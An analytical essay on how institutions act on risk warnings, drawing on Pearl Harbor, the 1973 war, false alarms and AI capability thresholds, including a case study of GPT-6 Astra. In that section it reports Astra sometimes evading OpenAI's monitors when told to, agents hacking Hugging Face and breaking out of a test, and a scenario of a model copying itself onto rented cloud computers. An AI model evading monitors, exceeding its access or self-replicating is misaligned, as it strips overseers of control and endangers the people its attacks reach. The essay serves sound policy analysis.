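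None of these experiments tested ministers or generals. Most also had a single correct growth rate, which the researchers stated or built into the numbers they showed. Officials planning for AI must choose among doubling times ranging from 89 days to eight months, and a presentation can make growth vivid even when it uses the wrong rate.

### Described odds and experienced outcomes

People also respond to a risk differently depending on whether they read about it or learn about it from experience. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev asked 100 students to choose between gambles, including one choice between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. Of the students who read those odds, 64 per cent took the certain loss. The other students weren't shown the odds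 and learned about the options by pressing two buttons as often as they liked and watching the results. Only 28 per cent of them took the certain loss.

Much of the difference came from bad luck in sampling. The students typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in all. Someone who tries the risky button seven times has a 48 per cent chance (0.9^7) of never seeing the large loss. Tim Rakow and colleagues tested this in 2008 by giving readers the exact frequencies that other participants had seen, and most of the difference disappeared. A 2018 meta-analysis of more than 70,000 choices by Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig also found that small samples were the largest cause. Some of the difference remained even when people had seen representative samples, and its size depended on the type of choice.

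The result also complicates the idea that people are simply bad at judging risk. *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality* (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2021) traces how quickly psychologists went from admiring people's statistical intuitions to despairing of them. An account published by the Association for Psychological Science attributes much of this change to experimental method. Researchers in the 1960s let participants practise and get feedback, while Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave them written problems and asked for a single answer.

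Institutions get both descriptions of a risk and experience of it. A hospital manager hears that an event has a 10 per cent annual risk, then goes through five years without it, which will happen 59 per cent of the time. Tomás Lejarraga and Cleotilde Gonzalez studied this combination in 2011 and found that people who had both a description and repeated feedback chose much like people with feedback alone. If managers behave the same way, a briefing will be most persuasive on the day it is given and less persuasive with every month in which nothing happens. That is a reason to hold exercises, which give people some experience of the rare event, although that experience can also be unrepresentative.

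### Words such as "likely"

Many warnings contain no number. In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the work, had in mind odds of 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase with him what they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

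Ten years after that estimate, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. The officer responsible for the wording later said he had meant odds of about three to one against. Kennedy approved a revised plan, and the invasion at the Bay of Pigs failed within three days. The wording gave him no reason to stop, but he had other reasons to go ahead, so we can't attribute the decision to it.

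Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) describes an experiment in which 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports assigned percentages to phrases that express probability. For many phrases, their answers differed widely. Climate scientists tried to solve this problem by defining their terms, so that "very likely" means a probability above 90 per cent. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues found that volunteers who read sentences from climate reports gave much lower figures, even with the definitions available. Readers' estimates were closer to the definitions when the number was printed beside the word.

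Numerical probabilities may also change what officials decide. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017) tested national security professionals and found that those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. But having to produce the numbers themselves made the professionals' overconfidence worse.

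Peter Haigh's view that AI models could "perhaps likely" break into some share of UK company networks leaves readers in the same position as Kent's readers. UK government analysts have a standard scale on which "likely" means a 55 to 75 per cent chance, but the scale doesn't include "perhaps likely". A bank's board could reasonably read the phrase as anything from a one in three chance to a three in four chance.

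### What experts expected of AI

Officials depend on experts, so it matters whether the experts have kept up with AI progress. In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict AI scores on several benchmarks. They expected the best model to solve 12.7 per cent of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, by mid-2022. The actual figure was 50.3 per cent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that forecasters were too low again in a follow-up contest for 2023 and that AI experts were further off than the forecasters.

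The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same panel of AI experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that this lets researchers follow how individuals change their minds. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute concludes that recent benchmark performance suggests the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

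Adding a fixed correction to every expert forecast in response would be a mistake. AI has improved fastest on benchmarks, and an expert can underestimate its performance on a maths test but be right about its effect on hospitals, or even overestimate it. Experts have also overestimated progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites evidence that people have long predicted human-level AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the time they were writing. In two surveys of AI researchers about five years apart, the median date moved from 2061 to 2047. The review leaves open whether the researchers were responding to evidence or repeating the old pattern.

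Research on officials has mostly asked what they think about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that most felt inadequately informed. This suggests that officials would welcome briefings, but not that briefings would work. An official can leave a briefing feeling well informed and still expect 60 intrusions next year when the briefer's figures imply 400. A briefer could test for this in five minutes by asking everyone in the room to write down how many incidents they expect in a month and in a year, then comparing the answers with what the figures imply. The bank chiefs briefed on Mythos in April 2026 could have done this exercise.

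### Pearl Harbor

On Sunday 7 February 1932, about 150 aircraft from the US carriers *Saratoga* and *Lexington* attacked the Hawaiian island of Oahu at dawn in a joint Army-Navy exercise. Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell had left his battleships behind and approached from the north-east in bad weather, and the defenders failed to find his carriers in time. Almost ten years later, Japan attacked Oahu's naval base at Pearl Harbor, also on a Sunday morning and with carriers that had approached from the north.

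Popular accounts exaggerate when they say that Yarnell wiped out the fleet at anchor, that his superiors ignored him and that Japan copied his plan. His aircraft concentrated on airfields, and the Army knew that an attack was coming because defending Oahu was the point of the exercise. The umpires doubted that carriers could attack the island against strong air defences without heavy losses. *To Train the Fleet for War* (2010), Albert Nofi's history of the Navy's interwar exercises, shows that the Navy did not drop the idea. In 1938, the *Saratoga* launched another surprise raid on Oahu. The evidence that Japanese planners relied on the 1932 exercise is weak, and they had their own carriers and war games. The exercise showed that a carrier raid on Hawaii was possible, but officers in 1941 could not have learned from it whether or when one was coming.

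Those officers received many warnings, which failed in different ways. In January 1941, the US ambassador in Tokyo passed on a rumour that Japan would start a war with a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. Naval intelligence forwarded it to Admiral Husband Kimmel, the incoming fleet commander, but added that it did not believe the rumour.

In March 1941, the air commanders in Hawaii, Major General Frederick Martin and Rear Admiral Patrick Bellinger, wrote a report that described the attack on Pearl Harbor almost exactly. They judged that an attack would most likely come from the air, probably from carriers and possibly at dawn, and that the best protection was a daily search in every direction. Hawaii didn't have enough long-range aircraft for that. Commanders there asked for more, but Washington was short of them and gave priority to Britain, the Atlantic and the Philippines. People had understood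 the threat and worked out a response, but the institution put its resources elsewhere, which may have been sensible given what Washington knew.

On 27 November, the Navy Department sent Kimmel what it called "a war warning". It told him to expect an aggressive move by Japan within days, possibly against the Philippines, Thailand, the Malay Peninsula or Borneo. The Army told Lieutenant General Walter Short, who was in charge of defending the base, that hostilities were possible at any moment, but also that he should avoid alarming civilians. Short believed the message, but he prepared for sabotage instead of an air attack. He had his aircraft parked close together so that guards could watch them, which later made them easy to bomb. He reported the sabotage alert to Washington, and nobody there corrected him. Kimmel wrongly assumed that the Army's radar was fully manned, and Short wrongly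 assumed that the Navy was flying long-range patrols.

The Americans had two last chances to raise the alarm on the morning of 7 December. At about 6:45, the destroyer *Ward* fired on and sank a small submarine near the harbour entrance. Headquarters had received many false submarine reports, so it asked for confirmation. Soon after seven, two radar operators saw the largest formation of aircraft they had ever picked up. The inexperienced lieutenant on duty was expecting American bombers from California and told the operators not to worry. The first bombs fell shortly before eight, and the attack killed about 2,400 Americans.

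Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) became the standard explanation. She called a clue to a real danger a "signal" and the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence around it "noise". US codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and in October 1941 they translated one in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where ships lay within the harbour. After the attack this looked like a bombing plan, but at the time it was one of many Japanese requests for information about ports, and officers in Washington did not send it on to Hawaii. Other evidence pointed to an attack on South-East Asia or the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter argued that the United States failed to anticipate the attack because it had too much irrelevant material, and that the relevant pieces stand out only in hindsight.

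The historian David Kahn disagreed, arguing in a 1991 *Foreign Affairs* article that there were hardly any signals to miss, because the US had intercepted no message revealing that Japan would attack Pearl Harbor. Japan had kept the plan out of its diplomatic traffic, and US codebreakers could read very little of the main Japanese naval code. Edwin Layton, Kimmel's intelligence officer, blamed Washington in his memoir *And I Was There* (1985) for keeping intercepted messages from the commanders who needed them.

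These explanations call for different remedies. If Wohlstetter was right, collecting more information could add to the noise, whereas Kahn's argument supports collecting more and Layton's supports sharing it. But the explanations are partly about different kinds of evidence. There was abundant evidence that war was near, and nearly everyone senior believed it, but little evidence about the place and date. Warnings about AI in 2026 have been similar, with many confident statements that serious attacks are coming and very few about which networks they will hit or in what month.

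### October 1973

Israel's military intelligence service believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft that could strike Israeli air bases and missiles that could deter Israel from bombing Egyptian cities, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis later called this theory "the concept". It had a good basis, including documents from Ashraf Marwan, an exceptionally well-placed Egyptian source. But in late 1972, President Anwar Sadat decided on a limited war to retake ground across the Suez Canal, for which he didn't need the aircraft. Israeli analysts kept relying on the theory after it no longer held.

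In the spring of 1973, Israel received warnings that war was close. Major General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war was unlikely. The chief of staff, Lieutenant General David Elazar, took the risk more seriously. From April to August, in an alert named Blue-White, the army raised its readiness, formed new units and brought forward purchases. The alert cost an estimated tens of millions of dollars. No war came during those months, so Zeira seemed to have been right and the money seemed wasted.

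By autumn, the evidence was stronger. On 25 September, King Hussein of Jordan warned Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syrian forces were in position to attack. At the start of October, a junior intelligence officer, Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, wrote that the large Egyptian exercise along the canal could be cover for a real crossing, but his superior didn't pass the report on. On 4 October, the Soviet Union began flying the families of its advisers out of Egypt and Syria. The next day, Elazar put the regular army on its highest alert, but Zeira still rated the chance of war as low, and the government didn't call up the reserves.

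Early on 6 October, Israel received word from Marwan that the attack would come around sunset that day. This time its leaders believed the warning. Elazar asked for a full mobilisation and a pre-emptive air strike, while Defence Minister Moshe Dayan wanted a smaller call-up. Meir refused the strike because she thought Israel would lose American support, but she approved a large mobilisation that morning. Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon, some four hours earlier than Marwan had said.

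Israel's defence plan assumed at least 48 hours' notice, because the small regular army had to hold the front while the reserves collected their equipment and travelled there. Israel got about ten. Around 450 soldiers were in the forts along the canal, and on the Golan Heights about 180 tanks faced some 1,400 Syrian ones. With so little warning, the reserves could not have reached the front in time even if the cabinet had agreed completely at dawn.

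Israeli forces also knew from intelligence reports about Egypt's portable anti-tank missiles and its dense network of anti-aircraft missiles, but they had no estimate of what hundreds of these missiles would do when Egypt used them together. Tank crews and pilots went into the first days of the war with tactics that suited the previous one, and suffered heavy losses.

An official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, blamed Elazar, Zeira and several other officers, and recommended that other agencies build up their own analysis so that the government would not depend on a single service. Uri Bar-Joseph's *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005) attributes even more of the failure to individuals. He argues that Zeira declined to switch on special listening equipment in the days before the war and let his superiors believe it was running. If he is right, some of them took the lack of reports from this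 equipment as evidence that nothing was happening, without knowing it was off.

### Whether better warning can prevent surprise

Richard Betts used cases like these to argue in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable. In his view, decision-makers cause the worst failures more often than the people who collect or analyse information, and reorganising an agency doesn't change how people think. Evidence about an enemy's intentions is usually ambiguous, so analysts have to rely on a prior theory, and any theory will eventually be wrong.

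Betts also pointed out that each popular remedy has a drawback. Planning for the worst case is expensive and can provoke the enemy. Asking several agencies for their views may produce a disagreement that the leader settles by following his own instincts. When an official devil's advocate is appointed to argue against the accepted view, the arguments become a ritual that everyone learns to discount. Betts thought reforms could help at the margins, and that governments should also plan for warning to fail sometimes.

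After the 1973 war, Israel's military intelligence service set up a devil's advocate unit, which still existed when Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023. The *New York Times* reported that Israeli officials had obtained the Hamas attack plan more than a year earlier but wrongly judged that it was beyond the group's abilities. The case shows that having such a unit doesn't guarantee that warnings will be judged correctly. It doesn't show that the unit was useless, since nobody knows how many smaller mistakes it had prevented.

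Other scholars think Betts is too pessimistic. Ariel Levite's *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987) compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. By then US codebreakers could read enough of the Japanese naval code to identify the target and the approximate date. Admiral Chester Nimitz trusted them, placed three carriers in ambush and won. Levite concluded that the failure at Pearl Harbor came mainly from poor information, which better collection can fix. Erik Dahl reached a similar view in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) after studying more cases, including terrorist plots that the authorities stopped. He found that broad strategic warnings seldom lead to action, and that success requires precise, tactical warnings and decision-makers willing to listen.

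The disagreement is partly about which cases to count. Scholars who study disasters will find overlooked warnings in every one, and will rarely see cases where institutions handled similar warnings well. Dahl's inclusion of foiled plots is therefore an improvement. But conditions at Midway were unusually favorable for intelligence, because the US was already at war and Nimitz didn't have to be persuaded that Japan might attack. Before a first attack, decision-makers have to accept that something new will happen, and that it will happen soon.

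Most of the AI warnings described so far are of the broad kind that Dahl found ineffective. AISI can show that a model can break into a well-protected network, but it can't say who will use the model or against whom. Agencies can look for more precise warnings, for example by watching for the first attempts on real networks. They can also make sure that their response takes less time than a warning is likely to give them. This second approach works even if Betts is right, but Israel had not taken it by 1973.

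### The cost of false alarms

Any institution that responds to uncertain warnings will respond to some false ones. Suppose that an alert costs C and prevents a loss of L if the attack is real. With a probability p that it is real, the alert is worth its cost when:

p × L > C

In an invented example, a hospital group can spend £1 million on emergency repairs to prevent £20 million of damage. It should act on any warning with more than a 5 per cent chance of being right, or more than 10 per cent if the repairs would prevent only half of the damage. If it acts on warnings that each have a 5 per cent chance of being right, about 19 in 20 will be false, and the policy will still break even. A director who hears about 19 false warnings will probably conclude that the security team is incompetent, unless somebody has explained the calculation beforehand.

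The formula leaves out how one alarm affects the response to the next. Hawaii went on full alert in June 1940 against a possible raid from across the Pacific and stayed on alert for weeks without seeing an enemy. The Blue-White alert of 1973 did similar damage in Israel because it raised the standing of the officer whose assessment proved wrong that October. In both cases, the people who judged the later warning remembered that no attack had followed the earlier one.

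Weather warnings provide better statistics. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) studied US tornadoes and found that they killed more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths. But when Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) interviewed people in South Carolina after two unnecessary hurricane evacuations, they found that the false alarms had little effect on whether people planned to leave next time. A tornado warning gives people minutes, whereas residents can follow a hurricane on television for days and see why the forecasters were worried. This suggests that an agency can keep some of its credibility after a false alarm by showing the evidence behind the warning.

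An alarm can also look false because it worked. If hospitals repair a flaw after a warning and no attack follows, nobody can easily tell whether the repair prevented an attack or nobody was planning one. People had the same argument about Blue-White, since Sadat may have postponed a spring attack for reasons of his own. Some of the money was still well spent, because the units and equipment the army added that summer were available in October.

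The possibility that a warning is wrong is one reason to choose responses that are useful either way. Fixing known security flaws protects a hospital against ordinary criminals even if no AI attack comes. Cancelling operations and keeping technicians on night shifts for a month lacks that benefit, and false alarms can tie up the staff who would have to deal with a real intrusion. An agency can order repairs on fairly weak evidence and wait for stronger evidence before ordering the expensive measures, as long as it has checked that they can still be in place in time.

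## Thresholds that are meant to trigger action

An institution can decide in advance how much evidence is enough to act on by setting a threshold. The threshold needs five parts: a quantity, someone who measures it, a cut-off, an action that is due at the cut-off, and someone with the authority to order that action. A flood gauge, for example, won't get a town evacuated if nobody can order the evacuation. The thresholds that governments and companies use for AI tend to be precise about some of these parts and vague about others.

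### Training compute in law

The EU AI Act sets a threshold on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Above 10^25 operations (ten trillion trillion), the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The developer counts the operations itself and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but unless the Commission agrees, it must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines and, as a last resort, order a company to withdraw a model.

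California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and reserves most of its duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10^26 and gives developers 72 hours to report. These thresholds help determine which developers the laws cover, and crossing them doesn't oblige a company to stop training.

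Compute has the great advantage that a developer knows roughly how much a model will need before training begins. But it is a poor proxy for danger. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, training with 10^25 operations achieves what would have taken eight times as many two years earlier, so the models that reach a fixed threshold become more capable over time. Epoch AI also judged that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, an older and weaker model. Like a test score, training compute doesn't account for how many copies of a model will run.

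Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), accepted most of the same weaknesses but recommended compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. That seems right if crossing the threshold triggers an inspection, but compute is too crude a measure to justify shutting a model down.

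### Developers' capability levels

AI companies base their thresholds on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability as one that could open new routes. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release. One with Critical capability also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

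In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws ("zero-days") of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 levels concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it could help more capable groups make new weapons with effects far worse than past disasters. Anthropic doesn't wait for proof that a model has reached a level. In May 2025, it applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had passed an earlier version of CB-1.

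These thresholds are written descriptions, so someone has to decide whether test results fit them. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the original 2023 arrangement because nobody outside the leadership could veto a risky step. He compared it to the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, when engineers could only advise.

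Outsiders can't easily tell who does the measuring either. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Severity scales and crisis declarations

Governments more often base thresholds on harm. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft from the US civilian cyber-defence agency, uses a six-level severity scale. According to the Greek business site ot.gr, the scale runs from Level 0 (white), an unconfirmed or trivial event, to Level 5 (black), an imminent threat to critical infrastructure, the stability of the government or people's lives. The plan applies from Level 2. From Level 3, an event counts as a "significant cyber incident", one likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, the economy or public safety. Federal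 agencies may then set up a joint group to coordinate the response.

Federal agencies assess the level themselves. The expected response is mostly coordination, with the FBI and the Justice Department leading the investigation and CISA helping victims protect their systems. If the victim is a private company, the government typically plays no part in managing the effects on its business, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Unveils New National Cyber Incident Response Plan*. CISA describes the plan as a flexible framework, not a set of step-by-step instructions.

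The scale rates one incident or a group of related incidents, which makes it awkward to apply to attacks by many copies of a model. Suppose 60 hospitals suffer small intrusions on the same day. Each might rate Level 1, so the plan would not apply. Together they could reach Level 3, but only if someone noticed they were connected. In the disruptions that ot.gr describes, Microsoft's services failed for hours, US regulators grounded flights nationwide, and JPMorgan Chase had a security incident involving customer data. Officials said they had no evidence that the wider wave was coordinated or malicious. They may well have been right, but a scale of this kind does not specify how many simultaneous small failures officials must treat as one event.

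A crisis declaration has a named decision-maker but often doesn't require any specific action. In January 2020, the World Health Organization's emergency committee split on whether to recommend declaring the new coronavirus an international emergency. The director-general declared one a week later, on 30 January. In that week, confirmed cases rose from under 600 to more than 7,800, partly because of wider testing. The declaration came with recommendations that governments were free to ignore, and many did little until March. By contrast, the UK's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 gives ministers sweeping powers to make emergency rules but leaves them to judge when a situation is serious enough. During COVID-19, the government passed a new law instead of using the Act. European officials who want agreed thresholds for escalating an AI crisis would have to decide both when to escalate and what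 action must follow.

### How far below the danger level to put the trigger

A threshold also has to leave enough time for the response. Suppose that a quantity doubles every d days and that the response takes L days to reach working order. If the trigger is at level T, the quantity will have grown to T × 2^(L/d) by the time the response is ready. To keep that at or below the dangerous level D, the trigger must satisfy:

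T ≤ D / 2^(L/d)

The trigger must therefore be set at least a factor of 2^(L/d) below the dangerous level. The table shows this factor for a 180-day response, using METR's 89-day doubling time and doubling times of four and eight months. For illustration, the third column uses an assumed dangerous level of a 40-hour time horizon. The last column adds the delay if testers check only every 90 days and the quantity passes the trigger just after a test.

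| Doubling time | Safety margin for L = 180 days | Trigger if 40 hours is dangerous | Margin with tests every 90 days (L = 270) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 4.1 times | 10 hours | 8.2 times |
| 122 days | 2.8 times | 14 hours | 4.6 times |
| 243 days | 1.7 times | 24 hours | 2.2 times |

An agency that assumes too long a doubling time will set its trigger too late. If it assumed 243 days, it would set the trigger at 24 hours. If the true figure were 89 days, the horizon would pass 40 hours about 66 days after the trigger, with nearly four months of work still to do. Testing more often and doing part of the work before the trigger are cheap ways to shrink the margin. An agency that has already signed contracts and trained technicians has a smaller L.

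The formula doesn't fit every threshold. It assumes steady exponential growth, but a success rate can't double once it has passed 50 per cent. Capability can also jump from one model to the next, as it did from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest range, and then a trigger set between the two models' levels gives no warning. The formula also doesn't help if nobody knows what level is dangerous, or if that level is higher than the tests can measure.

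It also assumes that growth continues during the response. A developer can stop the quantity from growing in its own models by stopping training, so it needs little or no margin. A hospital can't stop developers from training models, so it needs the full margin even when it relies on the same test.

### GPT-6 Astra

In early August 2026, OpenAI tested Astra, a then-unreleased model, and concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and restricted the model's access to networks and tools. It also used software to monitor Astra's reasoning and actions wherever the model worked as an agent, including in training.

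On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

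This is strong evidence that Astra can attack well-protected software, but rating it "Critical" still took judgement. The definition requires success against "many" critical systems and doesn't say how many. OpenAI described a browser, a browser engine and an operating system, and concluded that the evidence as a whole was enough. That was a sensible way to read an ambiguous rule, because wrongly rating Astra below "Critical" could have been much worse than wrongly rating it "Critical".

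OpenAI released the model on 3 September. At first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also encrypted saved copies of the model, required it to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, and monitored all external use that involved tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards might mistakenly stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

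Many of these controls date from August, when OpenAI had only a suspicion, so the suspicion triggered them more than the formal designation did. We can't attribute the whole response to the threshold, though, because OpenAI was also reacting to the discovery that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives both as reasons for stronger safeguards. The two-week pause in some training, for instance, followed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August, four days before it announced the designation.

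The hardest judgement was whether the safeguards were good enough. The framework requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but doesn't set a figure. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of getting through Astra's refusals at least once. In practice, attempts often aren't independent, and an attacker would still have to get past OpenAI's other filters and avoid suspension. But the refusal rate alone isn't enough to establish that the risk is small.

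OpenAI also found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its visible reasoning. When told to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes did so on certain sabotage tasks. In other, more reassuring tests, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security restrictions. OpenAI weighed these results and released the model, though another company could have applied the same rule to the same results and waited.

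The public warning of 7 August gave everyone outside OpenAI 27 days' notice of the release. An agency that needs 180 days to respond and started work that day would be ready on 3 February 2027, five months after the release. To be ready in time, it would have had to start in early March, about a month after OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. For slow institutions, the lower level, High, is therefore the useful trigger, even though it sounds less alarming. Restricting access reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because open-weight models with similar abilities may follow within months.

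### Different levels, changing promises

A government that based its plans on developers' thresholds would find that they differ between companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve companies and found many shared components, including capability thresholds and conditions for holding a model back. The details vary much more. OpenAI has a Critical level for cyberattacks, whereas Anthropic's policy through 2025 tracked cyber abilities without setting a formal level for them. A model with Astra's skills could therefore have crossed a threshold at OpenAI when Anthropic had no formal threshold to apply. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) adds that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that disputes about where a threshold lies can block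 action altogether.

Companies also rewrite their commitments. In 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* let the company develop a model further only if, after safeguards, it scored "high" or below, and release it only if it scored "medium" or below. The April 2025 version replaced those scores with a requirement to sufficiently minimize risk. Constantin reported that, by 18 August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework again while still deciding how to classify Astra. Some of this is reasonable, since a rule written in 2023 could hardly have anticipated agents that break out of a test. But a company that revises a rule while applying it can change the rule to permit what it wants to do.

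Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if safeguards fell behind, but version 3.0 dropped that promise for cases where Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The change is understandable, because a pause by one company might hand the lead to a less careful one. But companies are also most tempted to cut corners when competition is close, so Anthropic no longer promises a pause in the situation where people outside the company would most want one.

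In November 2026, both companies proposed shared rules. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) suggests that developers prove their safeguards are adequate before they cross agreed capability thresholds. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. To define the levels, OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

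perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to each actual next token. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Perplexity can still show progress after a model has answered every question on an ordinary test. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores also come from its internal code, which outsiders can't check. The proposal names a quantity to measure and an action to take, but it sets no cut-off and doesn't settle how it would be enforced.

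Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is more specific about authority. The Anthropic chief executive wants a law under which government agencies or licensed third parties test models and can block training or deployment when capabilities pass set limits without matching safeguards. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* describes another of his proposals, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successor. Even 90 days would cover only half of a 180-day response, and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own trial will last 14 days. Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* want stronger measures, including Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed banning AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

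### The case for if-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) sets out the idea behind most of these policies, which is that a developer must have specified protections in place if its model can do a specified dangerous thing. Mengesha and colleagues note that such a commitment settles who acts and how, without anyone having to predict when the capability will arrive. This is useful because experts disagree widely about dates. An agency that can't choose between a doubling time of three months and one of eight can still agree on what it will do when a model breaks into a hardened network.

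Setting a threshold in advance probably also helped OpenAI respond quickly to Astra. It announced new controls the day after its evaluators became worried, without first having to debate whether such a model called for any. Publishing the text lets outsiders hold a company to it, whereas a company that had promised nothing could have released Astra without explaining itself. Mowshowitz could criticise the missing veto, and anyone can compare the 2023 rule with its replacement.

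Companies can still back out, and Mengesha and colleagues expect them to give in to commercial pressure unless governments verify and enforce the commitments. OpenAI similarly argues for common standards on the grounds that its September pause hurt its competitive position. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. It also says the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But the reviewers are still OpenAI staff, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

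Governments also need their own commitments. Mengesha and colleagues suggest imagining that an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers today. Who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom would that agency have to consult, and what legal power would let it order the cloud company to shut the machines down? A government can answer these questions without knowing how likely the event is. If it finds that no agency has the legal power, it can ask parliament to grant it before any model reaches the threshold.

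## The Mythos briefings and the federal patching deadlines of 2026

CISA can turn a warning about AI into an order within the US government's own networks by issuing binding operational directives, which civilian federal agencies must obey. On 10 June 2026, it used one to cut the time for fixing the most dangerous software flaws to three days. The directive came 64 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and the Treasury Secretary warned the heads of large US banks about it.

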